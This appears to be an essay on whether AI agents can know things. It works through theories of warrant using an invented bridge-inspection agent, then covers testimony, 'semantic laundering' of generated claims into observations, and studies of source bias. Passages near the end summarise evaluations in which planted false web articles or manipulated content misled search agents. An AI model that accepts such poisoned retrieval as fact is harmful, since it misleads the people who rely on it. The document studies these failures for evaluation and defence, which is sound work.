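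In all these cases, the thinker is right by accident. Theories of knowledge differ on what is required for a true belief not to be an accident.

### Reliability

According to Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. This theory suits machines because an assessor can measure how often a process is right without deciding whether the agent has reasons. It also seems to explain the problem with the stuck sensor, which would be wrong about most welds.

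A single event has no success rate, so Goldman rates types of process instead. But every event belongs to many types, and its rating depends on which type we choose. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Suppose a bridge sensor stuck on "crack" reports a crack in a weld that really is cracked, and the agent believes it. If the type is "believing a crack sensor", and 95% of the crack reports from the bridge's sensors have been right, the process is reliable. If the type is "believing a sensor stuck on 'crack'", and one weld in a hundred has a crack, the process is right only 1% of the time. If the type is "believing a stuck sensor about a cracked weld", the process is always right.

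An engineer would say that the agent believed a stuck sensor. A good reason to prefer that description is that the fault explains why the sensor reported a crack, while the crack itself had no influence on the report. This reasoning is harder to apply to a neural network, because nobody may know which features of an image made the network report a crack. An assessor can measure how often the network is right about steel, about wet steel, or about wet steel photographed at dusk, and these rates may differ.

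A process that is never wrong may still fail to give knowledge. Boyce and Plantinga's *Proper Functionalism* describes Sam, whose brain lesion gives him many absurd beliefs and also the belief that he has a brain lesion. He has no evidence of the lesion, but the process that produces this belief is always right, since only people with the lesion undergo it. Similarly, a damaged memory chip might fill an agent's records with nonsense that happens to include "this memory chip is damaged". The record would be true, but nobody would say that the agent had found out that the chip was damaged.

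Robert Nozick proposed a different connection with the truth. Plantinga, in *Respondeo*, a set of replies to critics, summarises it in four conditions. S knows p if

- S believes p,
- p is true,
- S would not believe p if p were false, and
- S would believe p if p were true.

The agent with the stuck sensor fails the third condition, because it would have believed in the crack even if the weld had been sound. But this condition also seems to exclude some things a thinker can know. An agent may have excellent evidence that its sensors are working, yet it might still believe they were working if they weren't. The condition also doesn't work well for necessary truths, such as those of mathematics, because there is no possible situation in which they are false.

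### Access to reasons

Internalists hold that warrant depends mainly on things a thinker can become aware of by reflection, such as its evidence. The stuck sensor shows that these things aren't enough, because a working sensor could give the agent exactly the same evidence. The fault can also lie in the thinker. In a case that Roderick Chisholm credited to Alexius Meinong, an ageing forest ranger seems to hear his wind chimes and concludes that the wind is blowing. He is right, but he has become too deaf to hear the chimes and is hallucinating the sound.

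Internalists therefore add a further condition. In outline, Peter Klein's version requires that no truth would undermine the belief if the thinker learnt it. "The sensor is stuck" is such a truth. But some truths are misleading. Suppose a confused foreman has said that a working sensor is stuck. Learning what he said would weaken the agent's belief, but his mistake shouldn't take away the agent's knowledge. Klein therefore ignores truths that undermine a belief only by suggesting something false, here that the sensor is stuck.

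Plantinga objects that on this proposal a single false belief could destroy everything else the agent knows. Suppose the agent knows that weld 20 has a crack, but wrongly believes that the deck is 12 metres wide. From the width it can infer "either the deck is 12 metres wide or weld 20 is sound", since an "either-or" statement is true if one of its parts is. If the agent then learnt that the deck is not 12 metres wide, it could infer from this statement that weld 20 is sound. The truth about the width would therefore undermine its belief in the crack, and the same argument works for any other belief. A defender of Klein could reply that an agent that gives up its belief about the width should also give up whatever it inferred from that belief. That seems right, but it requires the agent to keep a record of its reasons.

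Laurence BonJour argues that reasons may be necessary for knowledge even if they are not enough. Gettier cases show that knowledge also depends on something outside the thinker's view, but they don't show that a thinker can know something without any reason to think it true. An animal might know where it is just because its senses work well, but the kind of knowledge distinctive of people requires more. *Proper Function and the Conditions for Warrant* proposes a compromise in which all knowledge requires properly working faculties, and beliefs that those faculties can't produce efficiently by themselves also require justification. On this view, the inspection agent could know what a gauge reads without any argument, but would need reasons to know that the deck can carry 40 tonnes.

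A machine can have evidence and still use it badly. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) gave language models different kinds of evidence and examined their answers and confidence. The models were confident and accurate when the evidence was true and relevant, but responded inconsistently when it conflicted. Irrelevant evidence, which should have made no difference, lowered both their confidence and accuracy.

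### Intellectual virtue

In virtue theories, whether a true belief is knowledge depends on whether the thinker deserves credit for being right. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) describes Linda Zagzebski's theory that knowledge is belief that arises from acts of intellectual virtue. Such an act has to reach the truth because of the virtue. In Zagzebski's example, a careful and fair-minded judge convicts the wrong man, perhaps because someone fabricated the evidence. Someone else then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the guilty man receives the sentence, but not because of the judge's virtue.

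The agent with the stuck sensor is in the same position. It may have checked the sensor's service record and compared the reading with last year's, but its care isn't why its belief is true. The theory is less clear about the working sensor in the faulty batch. There, the agent was right because it handled a good reading competently, so it seems to deserve the credit, although many people deny that it knows.

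Whether the theory applies to machines also depends on what a virtue is. Zagzebski treats virtues as properties of persons, and an act of virtue as one that aims at the truth. Ernest Sosa describes an intellectual virtue as "a quality bound to help maximize one's surplus of truth over error". A crack detector could easily have such a quality, even if it has no aims.

### Plantinga's account

Plantinga argues that other theories of warrant fail because they overlook whether the thinker's faculties are working properly. Sam and the forest ranger lack knowledge because something in them is malfunctioning. A belief therefore has warrant only if the faculties that produce it are working properly. Other faculties may be faulty, so an agent with a broken camera can still know what its strain gauges read.

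Healthy faculties can mislead in the wrong environment. In the first chapter of *Warrant and Proper Function*, Plantinga imagines someone who passes a cognitive check-up and then wakes on another planet. The elephants there are invisible to humans, but give off radiation that makes people believe a trumpet is sounding. If a trumpet happens to be sounding in a soundproof booth nearby, the visitor's belief is true but isn't knowledge. Plantinga therefore requires that faculties operate in the kind of environment they were designed for. A crack detector made for dry steel wouldn't meet this requirement under water.

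The part of the design that produces the belief must also aim at truth. A patient may be more hopeful about her recovery than the statistics justify, because hope helps people survive. Her faculties are working properly, but her belief has little warrant because the part of her mind that produced it aims at survival rather than truth.

Finally, the design has to be good: a belief formed in this way, in this kind of environment, must have a high objective probability of being true. An incompetent angel might try to create beings with true beliefs but end up with beings whose beliefs are nearly always false. If one of them happened to believe something true, it wouldn't know it.

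A belief that meets all these conditions has more warrant the more firmly the thinker holds it. Plantinga assumes that a properly working mind holds its beliefs about as firmly as it should, so an overconfident language model's confidence adds no warrant to its beliefs.

The account denies that the agent with the stuck sensor knows about the crack. If we count the sensor as part of the agent, it is like the ranger's ears, and one of the agent's faculties has malfunctioned. If we count it as part of the surroundings, it is like the stopped clock, which is a harder case for Plantinga because the person looking at the clock has good eyesight and is in a normal human environment.

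In 1993, Plantinga tried to handle such cases by distinguishing beliefs that serve truth directly from those that serve it only as part of a compromise, and he gave the second kind little warrant. For example, a straight stick looks bent in water because a visual system without this defect might have needed too large a brain. But in *Respondeo* Plantinga concedes that this distinction can't explain the stopped clock. A person uses the same faculties to read a stopped clock as to read a working one, so if those faculties aim directly at truth in one case, they do in the other.

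He replaces it with the condition that, in the immediate circumstances, this particular use of the thinker's faculties can be counted on to produce a true belief. A glance at a stopped clock can't be counted on to do that. More precisely, he suggests, if the thinker were to form a belief in this way in these circumstances, it would be true, and would still have been true if things had been moderately different.

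The new condition seems to bring back Goldman's generality problem, though Plantinga says his account has nothing like it. In the case of the faulty batch, the agent can count on the sensor on weld 14, which works, but not on sensors from that batch. Whether it knows about the crack depends on whether we take it to be using that particular sensor or a sensor from that batch. Plantinga accepts that there is no exact distance at which a fake barn spoils a driver's knowledge of a real one. He thinks any satisfactory account will be vague here because the concept of knowledge is vague.

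### What a trained network is supposed to do

The account relies on a design plan, which specifies how a thing should work. Plantinga describes it as a set of triples, each with a circumstance, a response and a purpose. When a car's coolant reaches 200°F, for instance, the thermostat should open so that the engine doesn't overheat. He says computers have design plans too. The engineers who wrote a conventional crack-detection program could list its triples, but nobody wrote a neural network's responses. There are three places to look for the network's design plan, and they lead to different verdicts on systems that imitate or please people.

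**The developers' intention.** Plantinga's central examples are things someone made with an end in mind. If the developers trained a network to imitate inspection reports because they wanted true beliefs about bridges, its design aims at truth. Its beliefs can then have warrant if imitation is a good enough way to reach the truth. But an intention supplies only a purpose. Plantinga mentions a refrigerator that works quite differently from how its designer expected, and leaves open whether it works according to its design plan. Most trained networks are in this situation. This reading also makes warrant depend on facts that seem irrelevant. If two companies trained identical networks on the same reports, one to inspect bridges and the other to write realistic dialogue for a film about engineers, only the first company's network could know anything about bridges.

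Plantinga allows for a master design plan, which specifies how an organism's way of working should change as it matures. A training procedure resembles this because it determines how a network's weights change and what counts as an improvement. If the training objective is to predict text or satisfy raters, the design does not aim at truth. A true belief about a bridge would then be a by-product, like the thumping sound of a heart, and would have no warrant even if the network were nearly always right. An agent's beliefs could have warrant if it were rewarded for matching what engineers find when they cut welds open.

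**The learned mechanism.** We could instead get the design plan from what the network actually does, but we would need to know what its parts are for. A full description of how the network responds to every circumstance, which Plantinga calls a max plan, is not enough. It includes how the network behaves when damaged, so nothing would count as a malfunction. One proposal is that a part is for whatever it did that led training to keep it.

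On this last reading, an imitator can have some warranted beliefs. Plantinga says that the purposes in a design plan are mostly immediate ones. The purpose of the kidneys is to remove waste from the blood, although this ultimately helps the organism survive. Similarly, if training kept a part because it represented the dates of bridges accurately, that part would aim at truth, even though the network as a whole aimed at imitation. The part that dated every concrete arch to 1962 would not aim at truth.

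An agent trained to please the county official could have one part that reads drawings accurately and another that adjusts the agent's final beliefs to suit him. Its belief about what the drawings show might have warrant, but its belief about the year would not, just as the patient's belief that she will recover does not.

This reading best fits Plantinga's view that different parts of a mind can have different aims. But he argues elsewhere that function has no purely naturalistic explanation, so he might not accept that training can supply a function without a designer's intention. The reading also requires evidence about which parts of a network produced a belief and why training kept them, which an assessor seldom has, whereas the training objective is much easier to look up.

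On any of these readings, warrant depends on the current design rather than an earlier one. Plantinga's example is a refrigerator that its owner turns into a food warmer. It then works well by its new plan, though badly by its old one. If developers train an agent on cut welds and later retrain the same parts of it to please its users, the agent can lose warrant it had before.

### An accidental copy

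Sosa's objection to Plantinga uses a story by Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate, Swampman, looks around and forms beliefs as Davidson would, but nobody designed him, and neither evolution nor learning shaped him. Sosa thinks Swampman could have warranted beliefs soon after his creation, if not immediately, even though he doesn't seem to have a design plan.

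Boyce and Plantinga offer three replies. They doubt that a person could come into existence by accident in this way. If one could, they suggest, he might also have acquired a design plan by accident. And if he has no design plan, it isn't clear that he has warrant, because nothing determines how he is supposed to form beliefs. His true beliefs would be accidental, as in a Gettier case.

The machine version is a faulty disk that happens to fill itself with a perfect copy of the inspection agent's weights. This is extremely unlikely but clearly possible, so the doubt about accidental persons doesn't apply. Allowing the copy to acquire a design plan by chance would weaken the account, because almost any mechanism that happened to work could then have one. The remaining reply is that the copy knows nothing. An engineer would find this hard to accept, since the two files are identical and testing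 one also tests the other. She could give the copy a purpose by installing it on a bridge, but it would be strange if that alone turned its beliefs about weld 14 into knowledge.

Plantinga is less definite about a case from William Hasker, in which a random mutation leaves Geoffrey blind but able to find his way by sensing magnetic fields. Plantinga compares him to a radio that works better after a small rock hits it. Geoffrey's new sense does what a sense of location is for, but not in the way his design plan specifies. Plantinga concludes that in one way Geoffrey knows where he is and in another he doesn't. Plantinga could say the same of a microphone that picks up cracks better after someone drops it, and perhaps of a network that has learnt a useful skill nobody trained it to have.

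### Whether reliability needs an aim

These cases leave open whether a reliable system must also aim at truth. Sam's lesion is a malfunction, so it doesn't settle the question. We need a system that works as intended and is reliable but doesn't aim at truth. A network trained only to imitate text could be such a system if a county's reports are edited so carefully that imitating them gets 99% of construction dates right. A reliabilist would say that the network knows these dates. Plantinga would deny this if the network's training objective determines its design plan.

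A network that imitates reports is right only while the reports are. If inspectors start copying a wrong date, the network will copy it too, and only developers who want true dates will correct it. But a reliabilist can accept this and say that aiming at truth is only evidence that a system will stay reliable. When the network forms a single belief while the reports are still accurate, it is hard to see what the network lacks. Aiming at truth seems to matter more for deciding whether to trust the network next year.

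### Five definitions made testable

Fierro and colleagues translated five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that a language model could meet. They also asked 105 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with a plain-language version of each definition. About 53 called themselves philosophers and 38 computer scientists. In the table, "agreed" means an answer of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" an answer of 1 or 2.

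| Definition | What it requires of a model, besides the claim being true | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Crispin Sartwell) | It is confident of the claim and everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | It is confident of the claim, and there is a rationale for it | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
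| Knowledge as basic (Timothy Williamson) | The claim is in its "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Virtue (Zagzebski) | It believes the claim, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Useful prediction (J. L. Austin) | It probably believes the claim and the relevant truths that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The second column's heading doesn't fit the definition of knowledge as basic, because Fierro and colleagues' version doesn't require truth. They advise against using this definition if "in the knowledge bank" just means whatever the model outputs. They also attribute justified true belief to Nozick, but his own account is the one above with four conditions.

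To show how the tests work, Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals. It answered yes, and also that platypuses have fur, as mammals do. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. They concluded that the model fails the true-belief definition. It passes the test for justified true belief because, when asked to explain step by step, it listed the features that platypuses share with other mammals. It also passes the test for useful prediction, which allows exceptions, because mammals usually don't lay eggs.

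The failure is less clear than it looks. People say that birds fly without meaning that penguins do, and the model's "mammals do not lay eggs" may be the same kind of generalization. Its longer explanation described monotremes, the group that includes the platypus, as mammals that lay eggs. The true-belief definition is also extremely demanding, since nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs.

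The tests for justified true belief and virtue have the opposite weakness, because the agent with the stuck sensor could pass both. Its belief is true, it can give a sensible rationale, and it may have been trying only to get the answer right. Zagzebski requires a thinker to reach the truth because of its virtue, but the condition Fierro and colleagues wrote for models omits this connection. They do suggest ways to look for something close to it. Researchers might be able to distinguish the mechanism a model uses to recall a fact from the one it uses to guess, a distinction Fierro and colleagues link to Plantinga's idea of proper function.

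They also asked whether language models have knowledge now. Among philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes. Computer scientists were divided, with 31% saying no and 34% saying yes, a difference of about one person. When asked whether language models could know things in theory, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists said yes. The respondents were volunteers, recruited partly through mailing lists, so the percentages may not represent either profession. They were also judging the models of 2024, so their answers may not reflect what they would think of current agents that read sensors and check their own work.

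### Positions since the survey

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (manuscript dated November 2024, online December 2025), Hila concludes that language models approximately meet reliabilist standards of justification but not internalist ones. Hila reserves reflective knowledge for thinkers who understand the basis on which a claim is true or, where they can't, consistently assess how reliable their sources are. On this account, language models reliably pass on information whose grounds people have already established.

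This describes a chatbot answering questions about published facts better than it describes the inspection agent, because before the agent read the sensor, nobody had established that weld 14 was cracked. An agent that also compared the reading with other evidence and asked for the sensor to be checked again would do some of what Hila requires, though whether it understood its reasons would remain in dispute.

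*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as defined by the philosopher Martin Davies. Davies denied that neural networks could have it, but the paper argues that features of language models' architecture meet his conditions, which concern how a system's internal states are structured and what they cause. These conditions don't exclude luck, so an agent could have tacit knowledge of how cracks spread and still not know about the crack in weld 14.

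*The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that language models have beliefs or knowledge, but holds that we can judge what they say as claims to knowledge. If a model without access to tracking data says a package will arrive on Tuesday, its assertion is unjustified, whatever is going on inside it. On this view, a model should assert something only as strongly as its evidence supports. This rule is useful for checking reports, but applying it would not reveal the stuck sensor, because the agent's evidence supported its report. An assessor would have had to inspect the sensor to find the fault.

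### Verdicts on three cases

An agent might date a bridge to 1962 only because many bridges in its training text are from that year. The theories agree that this agent doesn't know the date, even if it is right. They disagree more about reliable but opaque detectors. Suppose one of the agent's own networks reports cracks from ultrasonic scans and is right 98% of the time. Its developers trained it on welds that engineers had cut open, but neither they nor the agent can say what the network responds to.

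| Theory | Stuck sensor, cracked weld | Lucky guess at the year | Reliable but opaque detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | No, if we rate belief in a stuck sensor; yes, if we rate belief in crack sensors generally | No, since guesses of this kind are usually wrong | Yes |
| Access to reasons | No; the belief is justified, but a hidden truth undermines it | No, since the agent has no good reason | Not from the detector's output alone; possibly, if the agent has its test record |
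| Intellectual virtue | No, since the agent's care isn't why it is right | No | Yes, if a virtue is a dependable ability; doubtful, if it requires a motive |
| Proper function | No, since the sensor has malfunctioned or the circumstances are misleading | No, since the method is unlikely to produce a true belief | Yes, on welds like those for which its developers designed it |

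## Checking where a belief came from: documents, tools and other speakers

The inspection agent can detect a crack in the bridge with a sensor, but to learn that the bridge was finished in 1958, it has to rely on whoever signed the drawings, made the plaque or wrote the reports. Philosophers say a belief is based on testimony when it is held because someone said or wrote it. Most of the agent's beliefs are based on testimony. Its language model learnt from what people wrote, and even its trust in an ultrasonic scan depends partly on a technician's calibration certificate.

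### Trust by default, or trust for a reason

In 1748 David Hume argued that we believe witnesses because experience has shown us that their reports usually match the facts. Philosophers who follow him say that a hearer needs a positive reason to trust a speaker. Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. His followers say that a hearer may accept what a speaker says unless there is reason to doubt it.

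Suppose the agent finds a report that dates a bridge to 1962, and knows nothing else about the report or the date. Reid's followers would let it believe the date until something, such as the signed drawings, cast doubt on it. Hume's followers would first want a reason to trust the report, such as evidence that the county's reports gave the right date in 45 of 50 cases checked.

The usual objection to Hume is that nobody has checked enough testimony at first hand. Whoever checked those 50 dates probably used drawings, which are testimony too. The usual objection to Reid is that his rule helps liars. His rule is also harder to justify for a machine, because he based it on a fact about human nature that doesn't obviously extend to a web page written to rank highly in searches, or to text from another language model. A designer could sensibly follow Reid and have the machine trust the county's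 own archive by default, but follow Hume on the open web and have it trust only sources that have proved reliable.

The agent also has to decide how much weight to give each report. Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, point out that traditional ways of evaluating arguments ignore the source's reliability, while a Bayesian account can include it. Suppose the year is either 1958 or 1962, the agent starts out thinking them equally likely, and each report has an 80% chance of naming the right one. One report of 1962 makes the odds 4 to 1 in favor of that year, a credence of 0.80. A second, independent report of 1962 makes them 16 to 1, or 0.94. But if the second inspector copied the date from the first, the credence should stay at 0.80, so the agent needs to know where each inspector got the date.

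### How a guess becomes a measurement

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, by Oleg Romanchuk and Roman Bondar, describes how agents lose track of where a claim came from. In semantic laundering, a poorly supported statement passes through a trusted interface, such as a software tool, and the system then accepts it as well supported, even though its support hasn't improved. According to Romanchuk and Bondar, only a new observation or a new, independently validated rule of inference could improve it.

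In the inspection agent, it could happen like this:

1. The agent's language model reads a description of weld 14 and guesses that the crack is 4 mm deep.
2. The agent calls a tool named "crack depth expert", which sends the description to a second language model. The second model also answers 4 mm.
3. The agent's software files this answer as a tool result, in the same list as readings from the ultrasonic scanner.
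4. The agent writes "measured depth: 4 mm" in the inspection log.
5. A month later, another program reads the log and uses the figure to schedule the repair.

Nobody has measured the crack. If it really is 4 mm deep, an engineer who reads the log has a true and apparently justified belief, as in a Gettier case. Romanchuk and Bondar stress that the software's design causes this, so it will keep happening.

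To solve this problem, they divide tools into three classes. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report the state of the world. Computations transform existing observations by fixed rules, for example by sorting them. Generators, such as language models, produce new statements. The software may record the output of observers and computations as observations, but never the output of generators.

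An assessor can check for laundering by requiring a record of each claim's origin and type:

| Claim | Origin | Type | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld 14 returned an echo | Ultrasonic scanner | Observation | The scanner's last calibration |
| Average strain this week | Script | Computation | Readings from gauge 7 |
| The crack is 4 mm deep | Second language model | Estimate | A written description of the weld |
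| The bridge dates from 1962 | Inspection report of 1994 | Testimony | The plaque |

Testimony needs its own row because the paper has no class for it. The paper also counts database queries as observations, but a database can hold a date that a clerk copied from a plaque, or the second model's estimate of 4 mm. If the label depended on the tool, looking up the log would turn that estimate back into an observation. The label therefore has to belong to the claim and stay with it whenever a program copies, summarises or stores it. A repair date calculated from an estimated depth should also be labelled an estimate.

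### What the laundering argument proves

The paper's main result, the "Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing", assumes that the system treats statements from the agent and from its tools as interchangeable, that it accepts every tool result as an observation, and that generated statements can affect whether it asserts, qualifies or refuses to make a claim. If the agent then makes a claim and a tool containing another language model supports it, one generated statement has helped to decide the standing of another. The paper calls this circular justification.

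The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions, so the main question is whether real systems satisfy them. Romanchuk and Bondar say the most common designs do, and illustrate this with short sample programs. They did not survey systems in use or measure how often laundering leads to false beliefs, and they describe their result as architectural rather than empirical.

The word "circular" is also stronger than the proof supports. A second language model's opinion can be good evidence. Suppose engineers cut open 200 welds and found that the second model had been right about the depth to within a millimetre in 190 of them. If its errors are unrelated to the first model's, its agreement should raise the agent's credence. The paper excludes this by definition, because it doesn't count a model's generated output as a validated inference, and so concludes that better models could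 never solve the problem. A reliabilist would answer that checking the 200 welds is the external validation. The paper's warning is strongest where nobody has tested the second model, or where both models learnt the same mistakes from the same text.

Labelling also doesn't exclude every Gettier case, although the paper says it removes the conditions in which they arise. The stuck sensor on weld 14 counts as an observer, so the software would still label its report an observation.

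### The same argument under different names

A record of origin includes who said something. Current models weigh this inconsistently. In one case from Germani and Spitale's *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% when no author was named to 0% when the researchers attributed the statement to "a person from China".

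Michele Loi investigated this further in the October 2026 version of *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, beginning with 26 exploratory runs in which a model rated the same political argument under several names. An unexpected source lowered the score in one run and raised it in another. An argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing scored 0.65 without a name but 0.60 when attributed to a leader of the Social Democrats, because the model treated the position as inconsistent with her party's. An argument for loosening the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when attributed to a former finance minister known for fiscal strictness, because the model treated his apparent change of mind as a sign that the case was strong. But most runs presented the names one after another in a single conversation, so earlier answers could have influenced later ones.

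For the main study, Loi registered the design in advance and obtained each rating in a separate request. He used six fixed texts, two with opposing positions on each of three subjects: American AI policy, the German borrowing limit and Swiss nuclear energy. He presented each text under different names, and collected 2,976 usable ratings from five chat models and a separate evaluation system called Jev. These are the average scores that GPT-6 Sol gave the American texts under the names of CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and College Republicans, a conservative student group:

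| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.28 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.02 |

The difference between the scores under the two names changes by 0.30 from one row to the other, so the effect of the name must depend on the content of the argument, at least on the scale the model reports. A fixed bonus for College Republicans would make the difference the same in both rows, and a text that was simply better would score higher by the same amount under both names. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also showed changes of more than 0.05 on at least one German and one Swiss comparison, while GPT-4o and Jev stayed below that on every pair tested.

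The study has no ratings of unattributed texts, so it can't show whether the model marked CODEPINK down or College Republicans up. It also can't show why the scores differed, because the model may have reacted to the group's expected position, but the groups also differ in fame, expertise and credibility, and Loi did not vary these separately. He read the models' written reasons for only five pairs, chosen after he had collected the data, and such reasons may not reflect how a model arrived at its score. The small differences in GPT-4o's and Jev's scores don't show that names have no effect on those models.

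Loi's main concern is that the written reasons he read mix several questions. The reasons include doubt that an anti-war group would have made the national-security argument, and that doubt seems to have affected the model's score for the argument. An engineer who suspects a forged signature on a load calculation should check the signature, but the suspicion doesn't make the arithmetic wrong.

### Ignoring the source, or weighing it by stated rules

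Loi describes two approaches to writing norms for whether an agent should consider the source of an argument. On the "Platonic" approach, the agent ignores the source by default and judges the argument only by its logic and evidence. On the "Liberal" approach, which he prefers, the agent may consider the source, but only under stated rules that it applies equally to every side. He agrees that the source is irrelevant when the agent can check everything itself, as with a mathematical proof. But the agent can't check most of what it reads, and in those cases a speaker's interests are evidence.

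His main example of such evidence is the costly signal, a statement that the speaker loses something by making. Suppose a contractor earns money from each repair. It recommends repairing 95% of the welds that need it, but also 60% of those that don't. If it recommends a repair, the odds that the weld needs one rise by a factor of only 0.95 / 0.60 = 1.6. If it says no repair is needed, the odds that the weld is sound rise by a factor of 0.40 / 0.05 = 8. An agent that started with a credence of 0.5 should then have a credence of 0.61 that the weld needs repair in the first case, and 0.89 that it is sound in the second.

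The right weight for a source can therefore depend on what it says, so Loi's finding isn't by itself evidence of bias. But the direction of the difference needs explaining, because CODEPINK got the lower score even though it would be arguing against its expected position on national security.

Costly signals can also mislead. The letter may not come from the contractor, or the contractor may have too much work and lose nothing by turning some down. It might also give up a small repair to look honest before bidding for a large one. Loi therefore wants the agent to give extra credit only when the attribution is genuine and the cost is real and relevant to reliability. When the agent can't tell, it should state its uncertainty.

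To decide which norms are acceptable, he adapts a test from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A norm passes if nobody who wants people to be able to inquire together and correct their mistakes could reasonably reject it. He derives eight principles this way:

| Principle | What it asks of the inspection agent |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Show the reasons, evidence and judgements about sources behind each conclusion |
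| Costly-signal crediting | Give more weight to statements that carry a real and relevant cost |
| Challenge-responsiveness | Answer objections with reasons |
| Revisability | Change how it weighs sources when there is good reason, but not under social pressure alone |
| Calibration | Neither overstate its confidence nor hedge too much |
| Provenance | Distinguish what came from training, inference, the conversation and retrieved documents |
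| Representation fairness | Describe the sides of a dispute without distortion |
| Gaming resistance | Keep its judgement the same when only the wording changes |

Loi adds four habits. The agent should find out what position a speaker would be expected to take, based on the speaker's record rather than a stereotype, and what the speaker would lose by departing from it. It should judge separately the quality of the argument, the credibility of the source and the likelihood that the attribution is genuine. It should also consider what each source, including itself, is in a position to know. For example, a welder may know a great deal about weld 14 but nothing about the foundations.

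The best argument for ignoring sources is that real systems may apply these rules badly without anyone easily noticing. An assessor can test whether a system ignores names by changing the name and checking whether the score changes. But under the Liberal rules, a changed score may be right or wrong, and Loi accepts that two systems could follow the same norms and reach different conclusions. Anyone who knows that the agent gives more credit to statements that seem to go against the speaker's interests can also fake one. A model's prediction of what a group would say may be the stereotype that Loi warns against.

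A defender of the Platonic approach could also use a fixed list of rules to decide which sources to admit. Loi replies that what people stand to lose by speaking out varies too much to list in advance. That is plausible for politics but less so for a county's bridges, where a few rules, such as preferring signed drawings to later reports, might cover most cases.

The inspection agent can't ignore sources altogether, since it would then have to give an anonymous forum post the same weight as the signed drawings. Loi's proposal for mixed cases seems the most practical. The agent can check a load calculation with the author's name removed, and consider the author only for figures it can't verify, such as the thickness of a corroded plate.

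### What models do when documents conflict

All of these rules require the agent to recognise which source is better and favour it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's date of birth. Most models preferred government sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

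Repetition could reverse this order. When two social media users contradicted a government agency in separate tables, the models' probabilities shifted by an average of 34 percentage points compared with a single user. When one table listed both users as its source, the shift was only 6 points, although the evidence was the same. Showing one user's table twice, which adds no evidence, shifted the probabilities by 30 points. Instructions to ignore repetition helped but usually weren't enough. Training one small model further and prompting it to consider credibility reduced the effect by up to 79%. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step, so agents that can reason may do better.

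Repetition doesn't distort every task. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that it had little effect when language models graded answers, but that attributing the same content to named people lowered the models' ratings by 0.07 to 0.15 points.

A model may trust governments over strangers and still be unable to tell a reliable news site from an unreliable one. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a particular news site gave a different figure, and asked again. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the amount by which models changed their answers correlated at only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true claims, but no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones. The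 newest model tested was GPT-5, so current models may differ.

The models could partly tell which sites were reliable. When the researchers had them rate each site first, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the sites' actual reliability. Rating the site first also made the models' changes follow reliability more closely, though the correlation was still only about 0.09. A designer who follows Hume should therefore check that the agent both has reasons for trust and uses them.

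Reid's approach depends on noticing reasons for doubt. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether search agents do this. They built four invented worlds with 15,476 articles, so that the agents couldn't answer from memory, and placed one plausible false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65% to 18%. Many other articles contradicted the false one, and the agent could search without limit, but it averaged 6.6 searches and page views, up from 6.5, and remained confident. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The six models tested date from 2024 or 2025 and had no special instructions to compare sources.

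More recent results vary widely between models. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as search agents, each on 308 cases of manipulated web content. Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the attacker's claim in 31.4% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The same surrounding software made some models more vulnerable and others less so. An assessor therefore has to test the complete inspection agent, model and software together. One test is to add a false report of the construction year to its files, first as a single copy and then as several, and see whether the agent looks for the drawings.

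## Training an agent towards truth

An agent may accept the first date it finds because its training never rewarded looking for the signed drawings. A designer who wants the agent to have true beliefs about bridges therefore needs a training score that falls when its beliefs are false. Developers have scored models on how well they predict text, how much people like their answers, whether those answers pass an automatic check, and how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy.

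### Predicting text

A model that predicts text well reproduces what people write, including their mistakes, such as the wrong date, 1962, that inspectors copied from a plaque into their reports for thirty years.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measured this effect with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The questions covered 38 categories, including health, law and finance. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. We should expect this if the models learnt their false answers from text, because a larger model usually predicts text better and so reproduces popular errors more faithfully.

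A model makes up a birthday because it has too little data. When it repeats a misconception, it has plenty of data and has learnt it well, so more text of the same kind won't help. Lin and colleagues recommended further training on objectives other than imitating the web.

Developers now give nearly every widely used model some such training, so we can infer little about current agents from the 58%. But later training corrects only the misconceptions that its raters or checks catch.

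### Winning approval

Training on people's ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), selects for answers that seem right to the rater. When raters can easily check the answers, most of those that seem right are right.

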